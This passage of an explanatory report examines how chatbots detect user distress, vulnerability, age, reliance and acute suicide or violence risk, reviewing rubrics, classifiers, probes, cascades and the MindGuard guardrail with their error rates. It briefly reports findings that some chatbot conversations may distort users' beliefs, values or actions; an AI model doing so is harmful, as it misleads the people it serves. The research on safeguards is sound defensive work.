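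Claude also rechecked the "not vulnerable" messages and found a possible missed sign of vulnerability in 0.7% of them and a secondary or mixed signal in another 2.3%, which comes to about 480 messages. The test was probably easier than live use. The researchers had dropped 408 of the 553 conversations that Replika and Character.AI users donated, because they were too short or the user was narrating a story or playing a character unrelated to their real identity.

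The audit then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each category of message. All three mostly gave advice when users asked for help, but they differed when users expressed distress. For internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant kind of reply, perhaps because its users talk to many different characters. Part of the difference may come from how the conversations were collected, since GPT-4.1's came from a controlled study and the others came from volunteers who chose what to share.

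GPT-4.1's replies to the same 110 people also changed over four weeks. Its probability of asking a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week for internal distress and 6 for external distress. In replies to internal distress, it increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere, while direct disagreement contributed little to the change. A simpler analysis of the raw counts confirmed the fall for external distress but was inconclusive for internal distress. The mix of user categories stayed stable, so the fall doesn't seem to come from users bringing different problems.

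### A practical request from someone in distress

Suppose a user writes, "They let me go today and I can't see a way forward. Can you redo my CV by tonight?" This is an ordinary writing task, but it may also be a sign that the user is in danger.

| Labelling scheme | Likely result | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking, doing or expressing | Doing | The distress |
| The companion audit's five categories | Externally caused distress or help-seeking | Whichever one the model rejects |
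| Several labels at once | CV editing, distress about losing a job, possible hopelessness | Little, but the system needs a rule for combining them |

OpenAI's definition makes the loss unavoidable, because a message that contains a request cannot count as expressing. Other taxonomies have similar problems. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) tried to assign each of 44 categories of chat to task execution, socialising or exploring knowledge, but found six too broad or mixed to fit just one.

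Users often share something about themselves and make a request in the same message. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They changed OpenAI's definition of "expressing" to mean sharing emotions, statements or reflections. One of them read 400 conversations that the classifier had labelled as mainly "expressing", and nearly all contained a request for information, advice or a task. In such cases the chatbot needs the disclosure to give a useful answer, as when one user listed their symptoms before asking what a new medicine did.

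These mixtures also explain much of the classifier's error. Against human labels, its recall for expressing was 0.78 but its precision was only 0.35, so people had put about two in three of the conversations it labelled as expressing under asking or doing. By the end of the study the classifier put roughly a fifth of conversations in this category. Multiplying by precision and dividing by recall gives a rough correction:

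true share ≈ 20% × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 9%

The human labels covered only 194 conversations, so the 9% is uncertain. In many of these errors, the model detected real disclosure while the human rater gave priority to the request. That is a mistake when measuring how people use ChatGPT, but it might be preferable in a safety system.

Labelling whole conversations makes the problem worse. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled each message, then gave the conversation its most common label. This is reasonable for measuring usage, but a conversation with 19 requests about a spreadsheet and one message about wanting to die would be labelled "doing".

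Anthropic allowed several labels per conversation because its raters had found it hard to agree on just one. Its example is a conversation about trouble at work that includes advice on handling a colleague, career coaching and possible burnout. In every category except sexual role-play, most conversations also counted as interpersonal advice. Of the conversations that Claude judged emotionally significant, 14% fitted none of the affective categories. In many of these, the user asked for medical information, as a frightened person may well do.

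Giving each message a single label still has advantages. The shares of messages under each label add up to 100%, and a router that can send a message to only one model needs a single label. When a message can have several labels, each adds its own false alarms, and the developer has to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

The best compromise for a safety system is probably to ask separate questions, each with a few possible answers: what the user wants done, whose feelings or words the message contains, and whether anyone may be in danger. Classification can be quite reliable when the possible answers are clear. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's classifier had a kappa of 0.82 when deciding whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, compared with 0.55 when distinguishing between asking, doing and expressing. None of these studies tested whether separate questions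 lead to better replies. For the CV message, though, separate questions would let the chatbot ask what the user means by not seeing a way forward and offer to start on the CV in the same reply.

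## Inferring that a user is vulnerable

Vulnerability is a greater susceptibility to harm. It can last far longer than a mood, and it doesn't require an emergency. The user who wants a new CV by tonight could be a 45-year-old with savings and a supportive partner, or a 17-year-old who has told nobody about losing the job. Even if both are equally upset and neither is in danger, bad advice would probably do more harm to the 17-year-old.

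A user can be vulnerable without showing strong emotion or being in acute danger. A calm 13-year-old who asks how to lose weight is vulnerable, although an emotion classifier would detect almost no emotion in the message. An adult who is furious about a parking fine may not be vulnerable. Nearly everyone in acute danger is vulnerable, but they are a minority of vulnerable people.

The table lists the main kinds of vulnerability that a system might look for.

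| Kind | Possible evidence | What can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Mentions of school or parents, a stated age | A teacher or parent asking about a child |
| Isolation | Weeks without a real conversation | Contented solitude |
| Dependence on the chatbot | Panic during an outage | Long or frequent use |
| Mania or delusion | Growing certainty about a special mission or a plot | Fiction, religious practice, a real stalker |
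| Impairment | Being unable to work, eat or leave the house | A chronic illness under good control |
| Bereavement | A recent death, with lost sleep or appetite | An old loss mentioned in passing |
| Abuse | Fear of a partner or parent, injuries | Someone asking on a friend's behalf |

Several kinds of vulnerability can come with cheerful messages. A person in a manic episode may be delighted with everything, so a system that looks only for sadness or fear would miss their vulnerability.

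### A rubric with four levels

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed published methods for inferring vulnerability. The study examines how conversations with Claude might distort people's beliefs, values and actions. The researchers expected vulnerable users to be more susceptible to such distortion, so they wrote a rubric that a language model could use to rate a user's vulnerability from the conversation alone.

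| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stable, with ordinary stress and adequate support | Someone who has managed diabetes for 15 years asks for meal ideas |
| Mild | Usually one source of stress, with good coping and support | Someone heartbroken after a breakup is seeing friends and planning to try climbing |
| Moderate | Significant distress, major disruption or several stresses at once | Someone has panic attacks before work most mornings but still goes in |
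| Severe | Extreme distress, near-total isolation, severe impairment or a safety concern | Someone is drinking heavily, may lose their job and partner, and can't afford treatment |

The model first considers how distressed the user is, how well they are functioning, and how much support they have. It then adjusts for safety concerns, stresses that make each other worse, and barriers to getting care, though there is no formula for combining these factors. Someone who is sad after losing a job might be only mildly vulnerable if they are sleeping, looking for work and talking to a partner. Their vulnerability could be moderate or severe if they live alone and have stopped leaving the house.

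Some facts override this weighing. Suicidal thoughts count as severe even when they are passive, such as wishing not to wake up. Ongoing physical abuse, an active eating disorder and a medical emergency without care are also severe, while self-harm is at least moderate. One of the rubric's examples of a severe case is a user who is eating dangerously little and feels "amazing" and in control, though an emotion classifier might score that message as pride or joy.

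Being under 18 usually raises the rating by one level, so a teenager with normal stress is rated mild and one with a family crisis is rated moderate. Sharma and colleagues justify this by the effect of developmental stage on a person's capacity and need for support. Their data suggest a practical reason too, since some minors disclosed abuse or self-harm but had no safe adult to tell or couldn't get care on their own. But the rating then combines age with a temporary emotional state. A calm 13-year-old and a heartbroken adult can both be rated mild, although they need different protections, so a chatbot developer would do better to store age separately.

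The model must not treat typos, abbreviations or fragmented sentences by themselves as signs of distress. People often type that way on phones, especially younger users. If informal writing counted as distress, many teenagers would have their rating raised twice, once for their age and once for their style. The model has to check whether the user usually writes this way and whether anything else suggests distress.

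Ratings should rest on what the user wrote, but the model may infer feelings the user didn't state. For example, if a user mentions that a relative was recently diagnosed with a serious illness, the model may infer that the user is upset. This catches people who understate their troubles, but it also lets the model attribute feelings to someone who never expressed them.

None of the rubric's 16 examples involves mania or delusion. A separate scale covers delusional beliefs, but it measures whether the chatbot confirmed them, not the user's condition. A developer who used only the vulnerability rubric might miss an elated user with a grand plan, especially one who reported sleeping badly but feeling wonderful.

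### What the ratings found

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and any in which the user showed malicious intent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and about one in 48 showed moderate or severe vulnerability.

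Problems with relationships or isolation were the most common, followed by mental health. Most of these users had some support, but it had gaps. Most of the conversations also contained no explicit sign of self-harm, so deciding whether to show a crisis line requires a separate estimate of acute risk, even when the vulnerability rating is high.

The evidence that the ratings are accurate is limited. One person rated 50 English conversations on seven scales, including vulnerability, which produced 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is easy to reach on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Both percentages also pool all seven scales, and only 50 of the ratings were for vulnerability. If the match rate for vulnerability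 were also 74%, the 95% confidence interval for a sample of that size would be roughly 60% to 84%.

The 50 conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers deliberately included more cases that looked severe. That helps test the upper levels, but it can't show how many severe ratings in ordinary use are wrong. If Opus mistakenly gave a severe rating to one in every 1,000 conversations, those mistakes would make up nearly a third of its severe ratings. The initial screening also wrongly discarded some conversations. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it removed 9% of those with moderate or severe vulnerability, reliance on the chatbot or a related factor.

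Conversations with higher vulnerability ratings were also more likely to be rated as potentially distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. This supports the idea that vulnerability matters, but the same model made both judgements from the same text, so a general impression that a conversation was troubling could have raised both ratings.

The rubric can detect only the vulnerability that a user discloses or implies, so ratings can also change when users' lives have not. Measured vulnerability rose substantially in feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues thought it unlikely that people's lives had become steadily harder over that year. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different mix of people may have given feedback.

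### Estimating age

Chatbot companies have been more open about estimating age than about most other kinds of vulnerability. OpenAI says ChatGPT predicts a user's age from account data and the general topics they discuss, and that this prediction can overrule the age the user gave. The prediction can also change, so an account may switch to the teenage version after months on the adult one.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of ChatGPT for every user it can detect is under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). It reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and content that promotes extreme dieting, among other things. Parents who link their accounts can manage some settings but can't read the conversations.

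When OpenAI began introducing age prediction, it said that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version if the system was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. This protects more minors but also restricts more adults. An adult whose account is moved to the under-18 version receives an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Persona may request a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the selfie or the ID. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

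The only reported error rate for minors comes from the Wall Street Journal. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises the newspaper's finding that OpenAI's system "at one point" mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, which means its recall for under-18s was about 88%. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week would get the adult version. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The figure comes from an earlier stage of development, and the current error rate may be lower.

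The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version and objected to giving up privacy to leave it. There appears to be no published rate for these errors, which makes the 12% hard to interpret, because a system can miss fewer minors by restricting more adults. ChatGPT probably has about 800 million adult users a week, so each 1% wrongly treated as teenagers would be about 8 million people.

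Other companies also estimate age, but their mistakes have different consequences. Biometric Update compared OpenAI's system with YouTube's, which began estimating American users' ages in 2025 from signals such as their searches and viewing history. An adult whom YouTube mistakes for a teenager can appeal with a selfie, a credit card or an ID. Anthropic requires users of Claude's website to be adults. In December 2025 it said that its classifiers flagged users who said in a conversation that they were under 18, that it disabled their accounts once a review confirmed this, and that it was developing a classifier for subtler signs. Anthropic has a stronger reason to avoid false positives, because a user wrongly judged to be a child could lose the whole account rather than just some features. However, a minor whom it misses can use a product meant for adults.

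### Reliance on the chatbot

Someone can use a chatbot for hours a day without depending on it, so Sharma and colleagues measured reliance and attachment. Reliance is whether the user can function without the chatbot, and attachment is how far their self-worth and identity have become tied to it.

| Level | Reliance | Attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Studying alone feels strange after many sessions with the chatbot | The user looks forward to chats and thinks of the chatbot as a friend |
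| Moderate | The user returns three times in a day because nothing else calms them | The chatbot's approval means more than a friend's |
| Severe | The user can't choose lunch without asking | The user can't tell their own thoughts from the chatbot's |

The attachment scale covers only relationships between equals, such as friendship or romance. Deferring to the chatbot as an expert belongs on a separate scale for authority. Gratitude and deeply personal disclosure do not count as attachment by themselves, since a user who describes a trauma in detail may just find the conversation useful. A user who sincerely says they are in love with the chatbot and feels devastated by a neutral reply counts as severely attached, even if they still go to work every day.

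About one conversation in 400 showed moderate or severe reliance, and slightly more conversations showed moderate or severe attachment. Around a quarter of the conversations with reliance involved users whose other support had collapsed. The remaining users mostly had people in their lives but turned to Claude where those people's support fell short.

The most useful evidence of reliance is what happens when the chatbot is unavailable, which the chatbot can't observe. The rating therefore depends on users describing it afterwards, for example by saying they panicked during an outage. Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation separately, so a person who came back every night would look dependent only if they mentioned it. Account records could show the repeated visits, but not whether the person was struggling or just enjoyed the conversation.

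In one group of conversations where people described Claude as their only or main emotional outlet, about half called this a problem but continued anyway. These are probably the easiest cases to detect. Someone who has stopped seeing friends but considers the chatbot an improvement may never write anything that sounds like dependence.

### The objection that this patronises adults

An adult is entitled to take risks and to ask questions without explaining their circumstances. A chatbot that infers vulnerability may treat them as fragile because of a guess they never asked it to make. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appealed to a similar principle when he said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults", as Engadget reports. But an adult who wants OpenAI to stop guessing their age has to give a selfie or an ID to another company.

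The rubric by Sharma and colleagues lends some support to the objection. It defines vulnerability as a state of "compromised capacity for full autonomy", and its examples of moderate vulnerability include a parent whose eight-year-old has just been diagnosed with leukaemia. The parent is terrified, but is also researching treatments, talking to the medical team and preparing questions for the doctors. Many people would call that good judgement under pressure. If a chatbot gave this parent vaguer medical information because of the rating, it would fail someone who was using it well.

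The same answer can be safe for one person and harmful for another. Advice on fasting to lose weight may be reasonable for a healthy adult and dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) notes that an answer harmless to most people could worsen suicidal tendencies in someone with depression. It also tested whether language models took such differences into account, and on average they met its standard of safety for the particular user only 18.6% of the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

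*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the user's circumstances change the safety of an answer. It used 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask, based on real Reddit posts. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented users with low, medium or high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as low income, chronic illness and little social support.

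GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user. An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), considering how likely and serious any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated the same answers with and without seeing the user's profile.

| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
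|---|---:|---:|
| Low | About 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, money questions | About 5 | About 5 |
| Medium, health questions | About 5 | About 4 |
| High | About 5 | About 3 |

On this scale 5 is "safe" and 3 is "somewhat unsafe". Ratings fell for highly vulnerable users with all three models and for both subjects. The profiles of users with low vulnerability left the ratings unchanged or raised them, so simply having a profile doesn't explain the fall. But the judge may have lowered its ratings too much in response to descriptions of poverty or illness. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check its ratings against human experts' ratings, and they caution against relying on the exact size of the difference.

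The researchers tested whether users could solve the problem by describing their situation themselves. They added one, three or five facts about the user, such as income or debts, to each question and collected new answers. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the ratings that the judge gave without the profile. Five facts may have been too few, or the models may have used them poorly, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

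One of its findings does support the critics of covert inference. The researchers had professionals rank 14 facts by their importance for safe advice, and had regular users of language models rank the same facts by how likely they would be to mention them. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for money questions. So people may be quite willing to reveal the facts a chatbot needs for safe advice, though in real use they might be more guarded than in a survey, or might not think to mention them.

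This evidence is a good reason to take users' circumstances into account, but a much weaker reason to guess them, because neither study tested whether inferring vulnerability from a conversation makes the answers safer. When a user asks about fasting, a chatbot can ask whether they have ever had an eating disorder and explain why it matters. Asking works less well when the user is delusional, afraid of someone who can see their screen, or too young to judge the danger, so inference is easier to defend in those cases.

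Users' approval is not a reliable guide here either. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. That may mean people enjoy things that harm them, or that some want to hand over decisions.

An inference can also be more or less patronising depending on what the chatbot does with it. An extra sentence about the risks of debt is a minor imposition on an adult the system has misjudged, while a refusal or a locked feature is a much greater one and should require stronger evidence. OpenAI lets users see their age category in the settings and contest it. Adults wrongly judged to be isolated or dependent would need the same opportunity, and would first have to know that the system had made that judgement.

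## Detecting suicide, self-harm and violence risk in a message

A chatbot can take time to judge whether someone is isolated, but it has much less time to judge acute risk. Acute risk means signs of possible suicide, self-harm or violence that call for an immediate safety response. But people mention death and violence for many harmless reasons, and a detector that reacts to every mention also does harm. *MindGuard*, a paper by the digital-health company Sword Health about its own detector, argues that needless interventions erode trust and discourage people from disclosing more.

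### Why the topic is not the risk

Clinicians who assess suicide risk separate several things that a list of crisis words would lump together:

- Passive thoughts are a wish to be dead or not to wake up, without any thought of acting on it.
- Intent is some degree of determination to act.
- A plan settles how, when or where.
- Means are whatever the plan requires, and clinicians ask whether the person can get hold of them.

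The Columbia scale, a widely used clinical interview, arranges suicidal thoughts in five ascending levels: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, thoughts of a method without intent, some intent, and a specific plan with intent.

*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) simplified the Columbia scale to test language models. Four mental-health professionals labelled Reddit posts, calling levels 1 to 3 passive and levels 4 and 5 active. They also marked each crisis as ongoing or past, and ignored crises that happened to anyone but the writer. The line between passive and active is still blurred. The benchmark's definition of active thoughts includes mentioning a method, but the Columbia scale puts a method without intent at level 3, which the benchmark counts as passive.

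Models also had trouble telling passive suicidal thoughts from active ones. One post came from a homeless 18-year-old who was thinking about suicide but didn't know whether they would act. The professionals labelled the thoughts passive, and GPT-5 labelled them active. In a chatbot, mistaking passive thoughts for active ones is much less dangerous than the reverse.

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) uses only three categories, developed with clinical psychologists at Sword Health. A message is safe, shows an imminent risk of self-harm, or shows an imminent risk of harm to other people. The table applies both projects' written definitions to invented messages.

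| Message | MindGuard | CRADLE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| "I tried to end my life at 19, and I'm glad I failed" | Safe | Suicidal thoughts, past |
| "I'm drowning in work" | Safe | No crisis |
| "I'm scared my brother wants to die" | Safe | No crisis |
| "Some mornings I wish I hadn't woken up, but I could never leave my kids" | Safe | Passive suicidal thoughts, ongoing |
| "I've decided. Tonight is my last night" | Self-harm | Active suicidal thoughts, ongoing |
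| "My husband hit me again" | Safe | Domestic violence, ongoing |
| "I know where my manager parks, and he'll pay for this" | Harm to others | No crisis |

MindGuard can therefore label a message "safe" even when someone is in danger. The woman whose husband hit her gets that label because MindGuard's labelling instructions cover what users may do, not what others do to them. A chatbot that uses MindGuard would need another way to notice victims of abuse, or a brother in danger.

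The parent's passive thoughts count as safe because of what clinicians call protective factors, such as children the person wouldn't leave. The same message would be rated severe under Sharma and colleagues' vulnerability rubric. Both labels are defensible because the severe rating concerns how easily the parent could be harmed, while the safe label concerns whether the chatbot should interrupt the conversation with a safety response.

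Self-harm and harm to others need separate labels because clinicians have different duties in each case. They usually respond to self-harm by making a safety plan with the patient, but a credible threat to someone else can require them to protect that person or report the threat. Some developers use finer labels, such as the six crisis categories in *Between Help and Harm*, which include anxiety crises, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking.

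Threats are especially hard to separate from anger. MindGuard treats venting about a manager as safe and changes the label only when there is an identifiable target along with intent, planning or means. Abuse may involve no threat. In Sword Health's example, "She pushes me, so I push her back" may describe the abuse of an elderly relative, but it contains no word that a list of crisis keywords would include.

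### Five kinds of detector

Detectors that read more context usually take longer, and each design tends to fail in its own way.

| Design | What it reads | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Words and phrases in one message | Almost none | Misses indirect wording and flags metaphors |
| Embeddings with a small classifier | The general meaning of one message | Very short | Blurs details such as tense, or who is at risk |
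| Fine-tuned guardrail model | The message, usually with earlier turns | Short | Keeps to the categories in its training data |
| Reasoning model with a written policy | The message, earlier turns and the policy | Longest | Too slow for every message, and may misapply the policy |
| Activation probe | The main model's internal numbers | Almost none | Misses many cases when false alarms must be rare |

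Keyword rules are the oldest design, and a long enough list can catch many risky messages. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) described a system at Cerebral, an American online mental-health provider, whose filter searched patients' messages for 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". They reported that it caught 99.3% of crisis messages among the 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022. But one of their tables counts 28 crisis messages among those the filter discarded, which would put its recall nearer 95%. The phrases it missed included "tired of being alive". Fewer than 6% of the messages it flagged were crisis messages, so it would have been useless as the only check.

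Embeddings can represent "tired of being alive" and "I want to die" as similar even though they share no keyword. A small classifier then learns which embeddings tend to belong to risky messages. But "I wanted to die" and "I want to die" also have similar embeddings, and the difference between a past and a present wish to die matters a great deal when assessing risk.

Small fine-tuned models can be nearly as quick. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a classifier from Mila, a Canadian AI institute, that runs on an ordinary computer processor. It checks each of the chatbot's replies separately for encouragement of suicide. A version for users' messages is only planned. The classifier's F1 was 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller handmade set of indirect and coded cases, so high scores on synthetic text deserve some suspicion.

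Larger guardrail models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, have billions of parameters (the weights that training adjusts). They usually read the earlier turns too, so they are more likely to distinguish a past attempt from a present intention. They output a short verdict, and the probability they assign to the word "unsafe" can serve as the score.

Developers who use a reasoning model can start from a ready-made policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies several for its gpt-oss-safeguard models. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy. In a test that applied several policies at once, the larger model judged all of them correctly for only 46.3% of inputs, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal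 model. This is a strict measure, because an error on one policy makes the whole answer wrong.

### Reading the main model's activations

While a language model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. In a simple version, the developer averages one layer's activations over the message to get a list a, and the probe computes z = w·a + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function used in the GoEmotions classifier then turns z into a probability of risk. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe needs about a million times less computation than a separate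 language model.

McKenzie and colleagues' probes were built to detect conversations, including medical ones, that might lead to serious harm. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models set up as monitors. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes messages, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither was good enough to act alone where false alarms affect users directly.

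Evidence on self-harm itself is more limited. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on every layer of several models and found that information about self-harm became clearest in the last 3 to 7% of the layers. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for their broader task, so developers probably need to find the right layer for each model and type of risk. Results also vary between tests. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes for harmful content in one small Llama model had F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets.

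A probe also needs access to the main model's activations. Companies that run their own models have that access, but a developer who pays to use someone else's model usually doesn't.

### How a cascade works

A cascade runs two detectors in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks every message. Its threshold is low, so it misses little but raises many false alarms. The second is slower, uses more compute and is more precise, and it checks only the messages the first one flagged. OpenAI reviews self-harm content this way, and the classifier that monitors Ash also has two stages.

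Cerebral's keyword filter passed on 9,795 of the 102,471 messages, or about one in ten. A small classifier then scored these by the words and short phrases they contained, producing a shorter list for crisis specialists to review. Precision rose from under 6% after the filter to 66% after the classifier, and Swaminathan and colleagues put the whole system's recall at 97.5%. That may be too high, because they counted a message as harmless if neither the system nor the staff had flagged it. The median wait before a specialist saw a crisis message fell from more than nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of the remaining wait came from running the check only every ten minutes, which would be far too slow for a chatbot.

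The price of a cascade is that no later stage can recover what the first one discards. If R₁ is the recall of the first stage and R₂ is the recall of the second on the cases that reach it, then:

R = R₁ × R₂

If two stages each have 95% recall, together they catch only about 90% of cases, so the first stage needs a very low threshold. Cerebral asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed crisis, and settled on 20. At that ratio, a message with probability p of being a crisis is worth flagging when 20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 (about 0.048). The system used 0.01, which gave the lowest weighted total of missed crises and false alarms on Cerebral's data, presumably because the model's probabilities weren't accurate enough for the theoretical threshold.

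McKenzie and colleagues tried a different rule, which forwards the messages the probe classifies with the least confidence to a second detector that uses more compute. Their system picks the messages with probe scores closest to the median and averages the two detectors' scores. The combination beat either detector alone for the same amount of compute. But half of the test messages were high-stakes, so the median fell among the uncertain cases. In ordinary chat, the median message would be plainly harmless, so the rule would send messages such as recipe requests to the second detector.

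### MindGuard and its test conversations

Farinhas and colleagues built MindGuard, a specialised guardrail model with 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. It uses the conversation so far to classify the user's latest message.

To test it, ten clinical psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot. Each conversation was supposed to last 25 minutes and include at least ten messages from the patient. Three other psychologists then labelled each patient message in 67 of the conversations by majority vote, seeing the chatbot's reply only after they had rated the message. They labelled 42 of the 1,134 messages (3.7%) unsafe, 20 for self-harm and 22 for harm to others. The unsafe messages came from only about 17 conversations.

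All three psychologists agreed on 94.4% of the messages, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.57. Both figures are right. When nearly every message is safe, raters would agree most of the time even if they assigned their labels at random. Alpha compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement expected by chance D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The psychologists split on 5.6% of the messages, or about 64, which is more than the 42 labelled unsafe. In a two-to-one split, two of the three pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement (D_o) is about 3.7%. An alpha of 0.57 implies that the disagreement expected by chance (D_e) was about 8.7%, so the psychologists disagreed a little less than half as often as that. No classification of where risk begins can be much more certain than the psychologists' own judgements.

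Real crises are too rare to supply much training data, so Farinhas and colleagues generated their own. They created roughly 300 scenarios with clinical experts and had GLM-4.6, a language model, play the patient in conversations with a therapy chatbot. GLM-4.6 then labelled each patient message five times, and they kept the majority label. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, 38% of them unsafe. Some of the safe messages mentioned trauma or depression, or used metaphors about death, so that the classifier would learn not to flag a message for its topic alone.

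GLM-4.6 processed each whole conversation before labelling any of it, whereas MindGuard has only the messages so far. Some training labels may therefore depend on later messages that MindGuard would not have.

### How MindGuard compares with general guardrails

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. MindGuard's test set has 42 × 1,092 = 45,864 such pairs. The 8B version's AUROC of 0.982 means it ranked about 830 of them in the wrong order, compared with about 1,380 for Llama Guard 3 8B at 0.970.

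AUROC also covers thresholds that nobody would use. The false positive rate at 90% recall is more practical because it shows what share of safe messages a developer must flag to catch nine in ten unsafe ones. The last three columns of the table show each model's results at its default setting.

| Model | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall | Self-harm caught (of 20) | Harm to others caught (of 22) | Safe messages flagged (of 1,092) |
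|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 15 | 22 | 32 |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 14 | 12 | 14 |

At 90% recall, MindGuard 8B would flag about 34 safe messages, compared with about 72 for Llama Guard. That is a useful improvement, but precision would be far lower in a general chatbot, where messages that signal risk are much rarer.

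MindGuard 8B compares less well at the default settings. It caught no more self-harm messages than the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Its higher overall recall came entirely from detecting harm to others. It missed a quarter of the self-harm messages, and because there were only 20, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on them runs from about 51% to 91%.

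The comparison may also be partly unfair to the general models. Farinhas and colleagues scored each model by the probability of the word "unsafe". A reasoning model's answer is often fixed before it writes that word, so the probability may not reflect how doubtful the case was. This could explain why gpt-oss-safeguard 20B has a poor AUROC but reasonable default results. Also, withdrawal and loss of interest counted as self-harm risk under Llama Guard's instructions, whereas symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts are safe under MindGuard's definitions.

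AUROC also depends on how hard the safe messages are to tell apart from risky ones. Cerebral's classifier scored 0.82 on a test in which every safe message contained a phrase from the crisis list, and 0.98 on a month of ordinary messages. MindGuard's 0.982 was measured on one set of therapy conversations and may not hold elsewhere.

### The system test and the follow-up

A better classifier helps only if it changes how the chatbot responds, so Farinhas and colleagues had a language model play patients who began with everyday stress and later revealed a crisis. They ran each of 145 scenarios five times. When the classifier flagged a message, the system instructed the chatbot to give a safety response.

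Without a classifier, GLM-4.6 missed the crisis and carried on as normal in 25.1% of conversations. Adding MindGuard 4B cut this to 7.6%, a 70% reduction, while the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model cut it by 44%. MindGuard also reduced the share of conversations in which the chatbot engaged dangerously with the harmful content from 13.7% to 3.3%. Two other chatbots showed the same pattern.

These results are weaker than they look. The patients were simulated, and the LLM judge was GLM-4.6, which had also labelled MindGuard's training data. A classifier trained on its labels would naturally do well when GLM-4.6 graded it. Every scenario also contained a crisis, so a classifier that flagged every message would have done at least as well. All the researchers worked for Sword Health, although the company has released the models and the test set for others to check.

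*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, fixed one of these problems by using five psychologists instead of an LLM judge, though the patients were still simulated. It tested a cascade in which a classifier based on MindGuard passed flagged messages to a reasoning model, which filtered out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events.

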